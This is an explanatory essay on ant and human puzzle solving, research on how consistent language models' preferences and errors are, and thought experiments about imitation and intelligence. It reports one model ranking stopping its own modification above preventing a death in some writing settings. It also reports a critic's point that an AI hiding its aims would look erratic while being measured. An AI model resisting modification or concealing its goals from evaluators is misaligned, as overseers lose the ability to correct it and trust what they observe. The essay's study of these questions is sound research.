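Comparing intelligence across very different creatures is usually hard because they face different problems. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used a task that ants and people both do naturally, carrying large things together. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Pushing the long end straight in fails, and the load gets through only after a series of turns that isn't obvious.

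The researchers scaled the maze to fit ants or people. The ants mistook the load for food and tried to bring it to their nest. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the human groups had either six to nine members or 26. Some groups could talk, while others had to stay silent, avoid gestures, and wear surgical masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants did. Marco Giancotti gives the success rates in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*.

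| Solvers | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very few ever succeeded |
| Groups of about 7 ants | About half succeeded eventually |
| Groups of about 80 ants | All succeeded eventually |
| Single people | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| Silent groups of people | About 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| Talking groups of people | About 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

People did better than ants on average, though the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers. Working in larger groups helped ants enormously but barely helped people, and people in silent groups did worse than people working alone. Dreyer and colleagues found that silent groups tended to choose the move that looked best at that moment, which is usually wrong in this puzzle. They suggest that people who can't discuss a plan may back the move they expect others to choose, even if they prefer another.

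The researchers' own simulation suggests a simpler explanation than the Weizmann Institute's statement that the ants acted in a "calculated and strategic manner". In the simulation, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. With 80 ants, no individual can easily change the load's course, so it keeps going, slides along a wall and eventually reaches the gap. This persistent movement acts as a short-term memory that no single ant has. The method is like keeping one hand on the wall of a maze, and virtual ants that follow these rules perform much as real ones do. People more often took the direct route from one stage to the next, since they could imagine a move before making it.

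So at least two kinds of system can solve the same puzzle, one that works out moves in advance and one that doesn't. This is the clearest evidence from animals that similar abilities needn't come from similar internal organisation. In ant colonies, slime moulds and brains alike, many simple units influence each other until one option wins. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, a review, treats it as an open question whether they share a deeper design. Any shared design must be loose, because even an ant and its colony reach decisions in different ways.

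There is little sign in nature that organisms converge on rational choice as they become more capable. If they did, worms and slime moulds should be the least consistent, people the most, and ants somewhere between. But decoys sway slime moulds, lone ants and people, and the most reliably consistent chooser in these experiments is a colony of ants that choose inconsistently when alone. However, experimenters design these choices to produce errors, and they mostly record only whether an error occurs. Nobody has measured how often each species makes such errors in ordinary life or how much harm they do. A claim about a trend would need those measurements, and without them a gradual rise in consistency could have gone unnoticed.

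Kulveit and Hadshar write that most animals don't seem strongly agentic. To predict an animal, one usually needs to know its habits, instincts and limits as well as its goal. They guess that consistency takes extra information processing, and that most animals don't benefit enough from it to make up for the resources it uses. If that is the reason, it may not apply equally to machines. An animal has to find more food to support extra neurons. A company can buy more computing power whenever it expects better decisions to earn back the expense.

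## How consistent language models' choices and errors are

The relationship between capability and consistency is much easier to measure in language models than in animals, because each animal species needs its own experiment. A researcher can put the same questions to dozens of models, small and large, and repeat each question as often as the budget allows. If Krueger's thesis is right, the more capable models should look more like rational agents.

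The results are easy to misread because researchers use "coherence" for three different properties. In decision theory it means consistency among preferences and beliefs, which an agent lacks if a money pump works on it. Some AI researchers have instead called a system coherent if, when it gets something wrong, it gets it wrong in the same way every time. The word can also mean sustained work towards a goal, such as keeping to a plan through a week of programming. An accountant who always forgets the same tax allowance is coherent in the second sense, but she may still have cyclic preferences among foods or fail to finish her audits.

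### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of consistent preferences in language models, *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

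A model may pick the kayak on some attempts and not on others, so a single fixed number for each event can't reproduce its choices. Mazeika and colleagues instead treated each event's utility as varying from one attempt to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the kayak has an average of 1, a job as a fry cook has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction comes to 1, so the kayak should win about 84 per cent of the time. Software finds the averages and variances that best match some of a model's choices, and the researchers then check how well these numbers predict the rest.

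The predictions improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples had cyclic preferences, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the choice within each pair were random.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility by comparing the value a model placed on a lottery with the average value of its possible outcomes. The two values were closer in more capable models, even when the question didn't state the odds. For example, a model had to value a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and, separately, each possible candidate winning. For these questions, the size of the gap between the two values had a correlation of −0.68 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Exam scores therefore account for a little under half of the variation in the gap across models.

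Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6 per cent of the time.

Krueger's thesis predicts this trend, but there are also more mundane explanations. A small model that barely understands the two options will choose erratically, and its choices will become more consistent once it understands them better. Many of the comparisons also have an answer that nearly everyone would give, so a network that had only learned what people usually say about asteroids and kayaks would rank them consistently.

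The same study contains a hint that the preferences may belong to a character the model plays rather than to the network. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities it produced for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network can evidently produce quite different rankings, so the ranking it gives by default might be that of the assistant it has learned to play.

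Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities also became more similar to each other as the models became more capable. That would be a stronger convergence than Krueger proposed, since rational agents can want different things. But the researchers suspect the cause is overlapping training text. If they are right, the similarity reflects the models' training data and wouldn't extend to a capable system trained on something else.

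### Changing the order, the options and the setting

Critics doubted that the answers were preferences, since models' answers often depend on how a question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already tested for some of this. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs, and the utilities of the two models they checked hardly changed.

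The order of the options affected the models' answers when they had no clear favourite. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they can't declare a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and with this change the fitted utilities predicted the models' other choices much better.

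That is a reasonable defence of the averaging, but a model with one of Thornley's preferential gaps, which doesn't rank the two events at all, might also default to one letter. The study can't distinguish such a gap from indifference. It also treats growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although an agent can be indifferent between most things and still have complete preferences.

Forced choices can also make a preference look more definite than it is. The most quoted result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test with the same countries in which the model's preferences depended on whether it could give a neutral answer. When it could not, a ranking of nationalities appeared. A person forced to choose a thousand times between strangers from different countries might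 also produce a ranking they would reject.

The setting affects models' choices more than the wording does. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 events while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of events hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. But 60.8 per cent of events changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings.

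The relative values changed more. For a typical pair of events, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. If a model valued one event twice as much as a second while writing a news article, it might value the first almost five times as much as the second while writing a Reddit post. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a modification of the AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no writing task.

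Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to its setting, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least. This runs against the trend in *Utility Engineering*, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Sonnet's sensitivity may reflect writing skill rather than less stable preferences, since a better writer adapts more to the kind of piece it is writing. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wanted. In either case, a utility function fitted in one setting is a poor guide to the model's finer choices in another.

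### Improving one of the options

A utility function can fit a model's past choices well and still fail to predict new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for this failure by gradually improving one option. Suppose a model is offered a new car or a law that protects most of a forest, and it chooses the law. It should also choose a law that protects the whole forest over the same car. If it chooses the car instead, while agreeing that the stronger law is better than the weaker one, its preferences form a cycle.

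The researchers built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an event ordered from worst to best. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and unrelated event if it never chose the ladder event less often as that event improved. The models passed only 59.5 per cent of the time on average, although they picked the better of two versions from the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time when comparing them directly.

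Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the pass rate did not rise steadily with size.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size, and it helped more than moving from the smallest model to the largest. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that smaller models may gain consistency from distillation, in which developers train them on a larger model's outputs.

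A series of seven fails the test if it contains a single small dip, and most of the failing series did rise overall. But a flat series passes, so a model that picks the car every time, however good the forest law becomes, counts as consistent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent with reasoning on, but only 58 per cent of its series showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest share of any model. Some of its apparent consistency may therefore reflect a firm preference for one kind of event over another.

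*Incoherent Values?* also compares a base model with its further-trained counterpart, which could help to separate growing capability from training for agent-like behaviour. GLM-4.5, from a Chinese developer, passed 10.1 per cent of the time as a base model and 79.5 per cent after later training, with reasoning off. This may be weaker evidence than it looks that later training creates consistent preferences, because much of the difference may come from the measurement. The researchers read the base model's probabilities but counted the other model's choices. Probabilities show tiny dips that disappear in the counts when a model picks the same option 20 times out of 20. Despite its low pass rate, the base model's series followed a rising curve as closely as almost any model's.

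### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

Consistent preferences would matter less if they affected only answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, so the original finding about consistency holds up well for questions asked in the original way.

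They then had each model write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, sometimes one it ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome was at stake.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could have done better. The sponsor also affected their work, since entries written for a sponsor that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated cause.

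The result doesn't prove that the models lack goals, since a human employee might also write the same essay whichever charity would benefit, out of professional pride or because the sponsor sounded invented. It does count against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, because the evidence for that claim came from questions in which the model only had to name a favourite. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the models act on their ranking of 500 events, whereas the thermostat in the opening section acts on the temperature without having any such ranking.

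### Why a text predictor might contradict itself

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of scale will make a language model fully consistent. His reason is that a next-word predictor, when asked for a probability, works out which probability statement is most likely to follow the question, which is different from working out how likely the event is.

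Suppose two horses, A and B, are in the same race, so at most one can win. The network has learned three opinions about the race and weights them differently. The numbers are Goldstein's.

| | Weight | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Opinion 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable statement | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
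| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A person who was unsure which opinion to trust would average them and get consistent probabilities, since 21 and 25 add up to 46. The predictor instead outputs the most probable statement for each question. For A and for B, that statement comes from opinion 1. For "A or B", it is 30 per cent, because opinions 2 and 3 both give that figure and together outweigh opinion 1. The predictor therefore gives "A or B" a lower probability than it gives B.

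A bookmaker can exploit this. The predictor pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A wins and $40 for one worth $100 if B wins. It also sells, for $30, one worth $100 if either horse wins. It is now $40 down. If either horse wins, it collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither wins, no money changes hands, so it loses $40 in every case.

Preferences can become inconsistent in the same way. If the network assigns probability to several rankings of three options and always gives the more probable answer when comparing two of them, its preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), like the majority votes of Bales's company board.

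The arithmetic is right, but "never" is too strong. Goldstein assumes that the network spreads its weight over several opinions, none of which has as much as half. He thinks training on text favours this, since people disagree in print. A network could avoid the contradiction by placing nearly all its weight on the statement "21 per cent", and reinforcement learning that scores forecasts for accuracy would encourage this. A reasoning model could also work out the average before it answers. Goldstein considers later training irrelevant to his argument, but it seems to greatly affect whether his assumption holds. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1 per cent of triples, which also suggests that large chat models seldom get into this position, at least when choosing between familiar events.

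Goldstein allows that a model might stay consistent within a single conversation, where its input includes its earlier answers. The consistent agent would then be the conversation rather than the network, and it would disappear when the conversation ended.

Goldstein's mechanism isn't the only source of contradictions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. If the person would pay $300 for one hotel and $240 for another, and the two were priced the same, a $60 discount on the second should make them indifferent. The models' direct answers about such discounts disagreed with the difference between their two prices, often by a lot. In Goldstein's example, averaging repeated answers drawn at random according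 to their weights would give 21, 25 and 46 per cent and remove the contradiction. Ford and colleagues averaged many answers to each question and still found contradictions, so these must have another source. The judgements concerned someone else's preferences, though, so they show that the models' estimates are unreliable but aren't direct evidence of what the models prefer.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

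The study most often cited against convergence measured something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They asked each model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, or the share of the error that comes from scatter. Suppose a system estimates the weight of a 10 kg parcel many times, giving each of two answers half the time.

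| Estimates (kg) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9.9 and 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| always 15 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues used one version of this for probabilities on multiple-choice questions and another for programming tasks, based on which automatic tests the code passed. They collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and far behind today's best models.

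Their firmest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, across science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in most cases, but attempts that happened to run long had much more of it. Averaging several answers to the same question also lowered it, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent acting in the outside world usually can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

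Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the rise was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. They took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

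### What the critics said

The forum writer RobertM objected to the measure itself in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent even though it rarely went wrong, like the system that estimates 9.9 and 10.1 kg. A rock would score as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM saw no reason why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that a powerful system wouldn't pursue its own goals.

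Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an ideal player's moves vary from one attempt to the next. A measure that treats all variation as noise would count some skilful behaviour as disorder.

One objection is that task difficulty could explain the main result. Models reason for longer on harder questions and make more mistakes on them. If most mistakes are slips that vary from one attempt to the next, variance will account for more of the error on hard questions, and the finding is nearly trivial. It isn't completely trivial, because models can also make the same mistake on a hard question every time, such as repeating a popular misconception.

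Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. This method controls for differences between questions, but on some questions a long argument may be able to make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can. The difference in error-incoherence would then reflect a property of the questions rather than of the models.

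RobertM also thought the researchers had concluded too much from the effect of size, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions. The small networks trained to find the bottom of a bowl went wrong because they lacked the ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

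Hägele and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that language models are dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step, and that almost no possible dynamical systems steadily optimise a fixed objective. RobertM's post answers with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so rarity among all possible systems is weak evidence of what training will find.

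One of the researchers replied to RobertM that calling the property "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence", and their revised summary describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still regard the results as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

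A defender of the paper argued that a highly competent system with the wrong goal should do what serves that goal every time, so its failures should repeat, and failures that vary are evidence against such a goal. RobertM answered that a system hiding its aims would look friendly and erratic for as long as anyone was measuring it. The defender's argument works for systems that aren't hiding anything, which may well include the models in the study, but those aren't the systems people worry about most.

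None of these studies measured sustained work towards a goal. Hägele and colleagues came closest with their programming tasks, but they recorded how much the results varied between attempts, not whether a model kept to its purpose during one. These two measures can rank programmers in opposite orders. A programmer who finishes 99 per cent of her projects and fails at random on the rest has an error-incoherence of 99 per cent, while one who always gives up at the same step has an error-incoherence of 0. Only performance on long tasks would show which of them is better at sustained work.

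## Thought experiments about imitation and intelligence

A language model may rank a kayak above an asteroid strike because it weighs outcomes, or because people usually write as if they had that preference. The same doubt applies to almost everything these models do well. But people mean several things when they say that a model is "only imitating", and some of them are compatible with intelligence. Philosophers and linguists have distinguished these meanings mostly by imagining speakers that talk well for the wrong reasons, and they did much of this work decades before large language models existed.

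### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game of imitation. He thought that settling the question by how people ordinarily use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

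Turing thought this kind of questioning could distinguish understanding from mere repetition. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared a version of the imitation game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

How well Turing's game tests for intelligence depends on the interrogator. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recalls a short program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes a friendly chat from questioning by an expert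 who is trying to expose the program, and a program can do well in the first and still fail the second. Language models have now passed some versions of Turing's game, so it matters whether something unintelligent could pass even with an expert asking the questions.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argued that a machine could converse sensibly without being intelligent. In his thought experiment, a large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second speaker's remarks all make sense. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the reply. When the interrogator types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences typed so far, and so on. This machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead,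 can reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any cleverness in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.

Block compares Blockhead to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He rules out only some ways of producing it, and accepts that Martians who process information very differently from us could be intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what Blockhead would need to be intelligent.

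Nobody could build Blockhead, because it would have to store far more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block discusses a rough count that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred such sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how soon the machine would run out of storage. He generously assumed that the universe could store one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, or 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre, since physics suggests that storing information more densely would create a black hole. The part of the universe that could affect us is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit per letter, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible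 texts of n letters, and 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰ when n is about 670. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of conversation. Even a universe that could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would be full after about 800 words. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes his later calculation, which lowers the limit to a few seconds.

A machine could get through one particular conversation with only the replies to the questions asked, but it can't know in advance what those questions will be. Shieber therefore treats the test as a form of sampling. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of replying sensibly in at least 75 out of 100 randomly chosen ones would be no more than about 1 in 500. For at least 750 out of 1,000, it would be no more than about 1 in 10²⁷.

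Block answers that Blockhead only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Shieber accepts this point. Passing a long test therefore doesn't logically prove intelligence, but it does show that a real machine didn't pass by looking up whole conversations.

Language models are much too small to store even their own training text. Gilestro's example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. Models do still memorise particular passages. Compression doesn't prove understanding, since zip programs compress text too.

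Block also considered a machine that combines a smaller list with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Its replies would be imperfect, but so are those of people, who get bored and misread questions. This hybrid is much closer than Blockhead to what critics of language models have in mind. They suspect that a model uses some rules to join remembered fragments well enough for most conversations, and Shieber's calculation doesn't rule that out.

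### Symbols without meanings

The philosopher John Searle aimed his argument at all programs, including ones that do far more than look things up. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he discusses a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man storms out of a restaurant without paying after his hamburger arrives burnt. Such a program could report that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail.

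Searle imagines doing the program's job himself in Chinese, which he can't read. People pass stories and questions into his room, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the stories are about hamburgers. He concludes that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

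According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and paper, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing out that the brain as a whole understands language, although no single neuron or brain region does. This doesn't fully address Searle's answer, in which the man has become the whole system. A better defence is that a person can carry out a process without sharing its abilities. Someone who had never learned chess could beat a champion, very slowly, by working through a good chess program by hand in coded symbols. Even after memorising the program, that person couldn't say who was winning. The skill would belong to the process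 rather than the person, and the same might be true of understanding.

Searle may be right that skill isn't understanding. But he allows the Chinese room to give perfect answers, so his argument gives no reason to expect a program to fail at any task, and no test of ability could count for or against the argument. Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by what a system can achieve, so a room that coped with a wide enough range of tasks would be intelligent by their definition, whether or not it understood them.

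In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment that predicts a failure of imitation. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen any of the things they discuss, but it becomes excellent at predicting which signals follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk, and when the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, general praise is a good enough reply. But when the islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which involves a connection between words and something outside language.

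The octopus fails partly because it has overheard so little. The sensible advice that chat models give about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because people have written a great deal about bears. Testing their claim would require a situation that no text describes, which is hard to find when the training text covers most of the web. The story also assumes that patterns in messages reveal almost nothing about the world behind them. That may be wrong, since researchers have found a record of the board inside a network trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello.

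*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender and three co-authors, gave this kind of scepticism its popular name. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the environmental harm from training and the risk that readers will mistake fluency for comprehension. Gilestro thinks the paper's description of language models was reasonable for the systems of the time, and objects only to people who still use that description.

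That description claims that a model stitches text together "haphazardly" and that it does so "without any reference to meaning". If the stitching is haphazard, the model should fail on unfamiliar problems, so success on them counts against the first claim. The second claim may be like Searle's, in which case performance can't test it.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. He concludes that networks trained on human text, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can be better than the people who wrote it, although calling them imitations suggests otherwise.

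Suppose each line of a list gives the product of two three-digit primes, then the primes themselves, smaller first. The list's author picks 211 and 307, multiplies them, and writes "64,777, 211, 307". A network that has read as far as 64,777 must factor it to predict the next number with certainty. If the network instead assigns equal probability to all 143 three-digit primes, its surprisal is ln 143, or about 5. If it can find the factors, its surprisal is 0. Training therefore rewards the ability to factor, although the author only had to multiply.

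Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists only have to record an experiment's result, while the network has to predict it. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the network must predict word by word, with a limited number of steps for each. The network also has to predict people's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man well enough to play him making exactly the errors he would make, which doesn't show that she is prone to them herself.

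The word "imitation" can mean two things. An ordinary imitator only has to produce something of the right kind, such as any convincing list of primes. Training, however, scores a network on how well it predicts the exact words a person wrote, given the preceding text.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had claimed too much. One objected that he had concluded that the trained network is a predictor after showing only that the training task is prediction. The same reader rejected his statement that the task is harder than being human, arguing that performance at human tasks has no upper limit either. Neither objection refutes the narrower claim that training on text keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, so a network's skills needn't stop at the level of the people who wrote the text.

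That claim is about what training rewards, which a network may never learn to do. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't factorise large numbers this way. A network that can't find the factors will make a vague guess, which may be good enough for most of the web. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether any given network has learned to reason, but it does undermine the inference that a system can't reason because it only predicts the next word. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, adds that people are also predictors at the corresponding level of description, since their brains predict the next sensory input.

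### The actor and the part

If a network is like an actress, its abilities may differ from those of the characters it plays. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops this idea. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes a definition of a simulator as any model trained to predict data, which can produce new sequences by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. It simulates the people who appear in its text. Alexander's *Janus Simulators* contrasts simulators with the kinds of AI that early writers on AI safety had in mind, such as an agent that pursues a built-in goal without further instructions.

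Shanahan and two co-authors made a similar proposal in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions chooses an object at the start, but a chat model may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the guesser reruns that last step, the model may name a different object that also fits. The paper suggests that a model likewise keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

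This makes a model's failures harder to interpret. A network continuing a schoolchild's homework may include a mistake it could have avoided, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. But a network that plays a genius without having a genius's ability can only write something that sounds like genius. A correct solution to a hard new problem therefore can't be dismissed as the model playing a clever character, though the model's statements about what it wants could be.

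Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and solving problems seems much more like calculation. Some people would still say that a simulated thinker doesn't really think, and Block once came close to this view. He doubted that a robot would be thinking if it worked out a person's every response from a theory of that person's psychology, although Shieber reports that Block later decided this went too far.

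The simulator view bears on the convergence question because it describes how a network could be very capable while only its characters have goals. Yudkowsky rejects both the words "simulator" and "imitator". He points out that someone who predicts how a flint will break doesn't do it by behaving like a flint. A network that predicts people may likewise think nothing like them.

### The mimicry trap

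Gilestro thinks many people who call language models imitators have made it impossible for any evidence to prove them wrong. His "mimicry trap" has three elements:

- Someone has already decided that a certain kind of thing can't have some mental ability.
- The thing then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else.
- The sceptic reclassifies what it did as imitation, which leaves the original decision intact.

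Gilestro accepts that each of these can be reasonable by itself, but he argues they become a trap when no possible evidence could change the sceptic's mind. He offers seven tests for detecting this trap.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change the sceptic's mind? |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? |
| Ontological precedence | Does the verdict follow from what the thing is, whatever it does? |
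| Consistency | Would the sceptic apply the same standard to a person? |
| Goal-post | Did the standard change after something met it? |
| Mechanism | Is the complaint about how the thing works and not what it does? |
| Contamination | Does having learned from examples disqualify it? |

An argument that fails the test of falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence is in the trap. Failing one of the other four tests can reflect a sensible objection, so Gilestro counts those failures only when someone applies the objection wholesale. For example, it is reasonable to ask whether a model has seen a particular exam question before, but not to dismiss every result because the model learned from text, since people learn from text too.

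He finds the same pattern in the study of animals. As New Caledonian crows performed one impressive feat after another, sceptics attributed their behaviour to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a narrow adaptation. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this kind of scepticism "anthropodenial". The philosopher Cameron Buckner described the related mistake of judging animals against an inflated picture of how people think.

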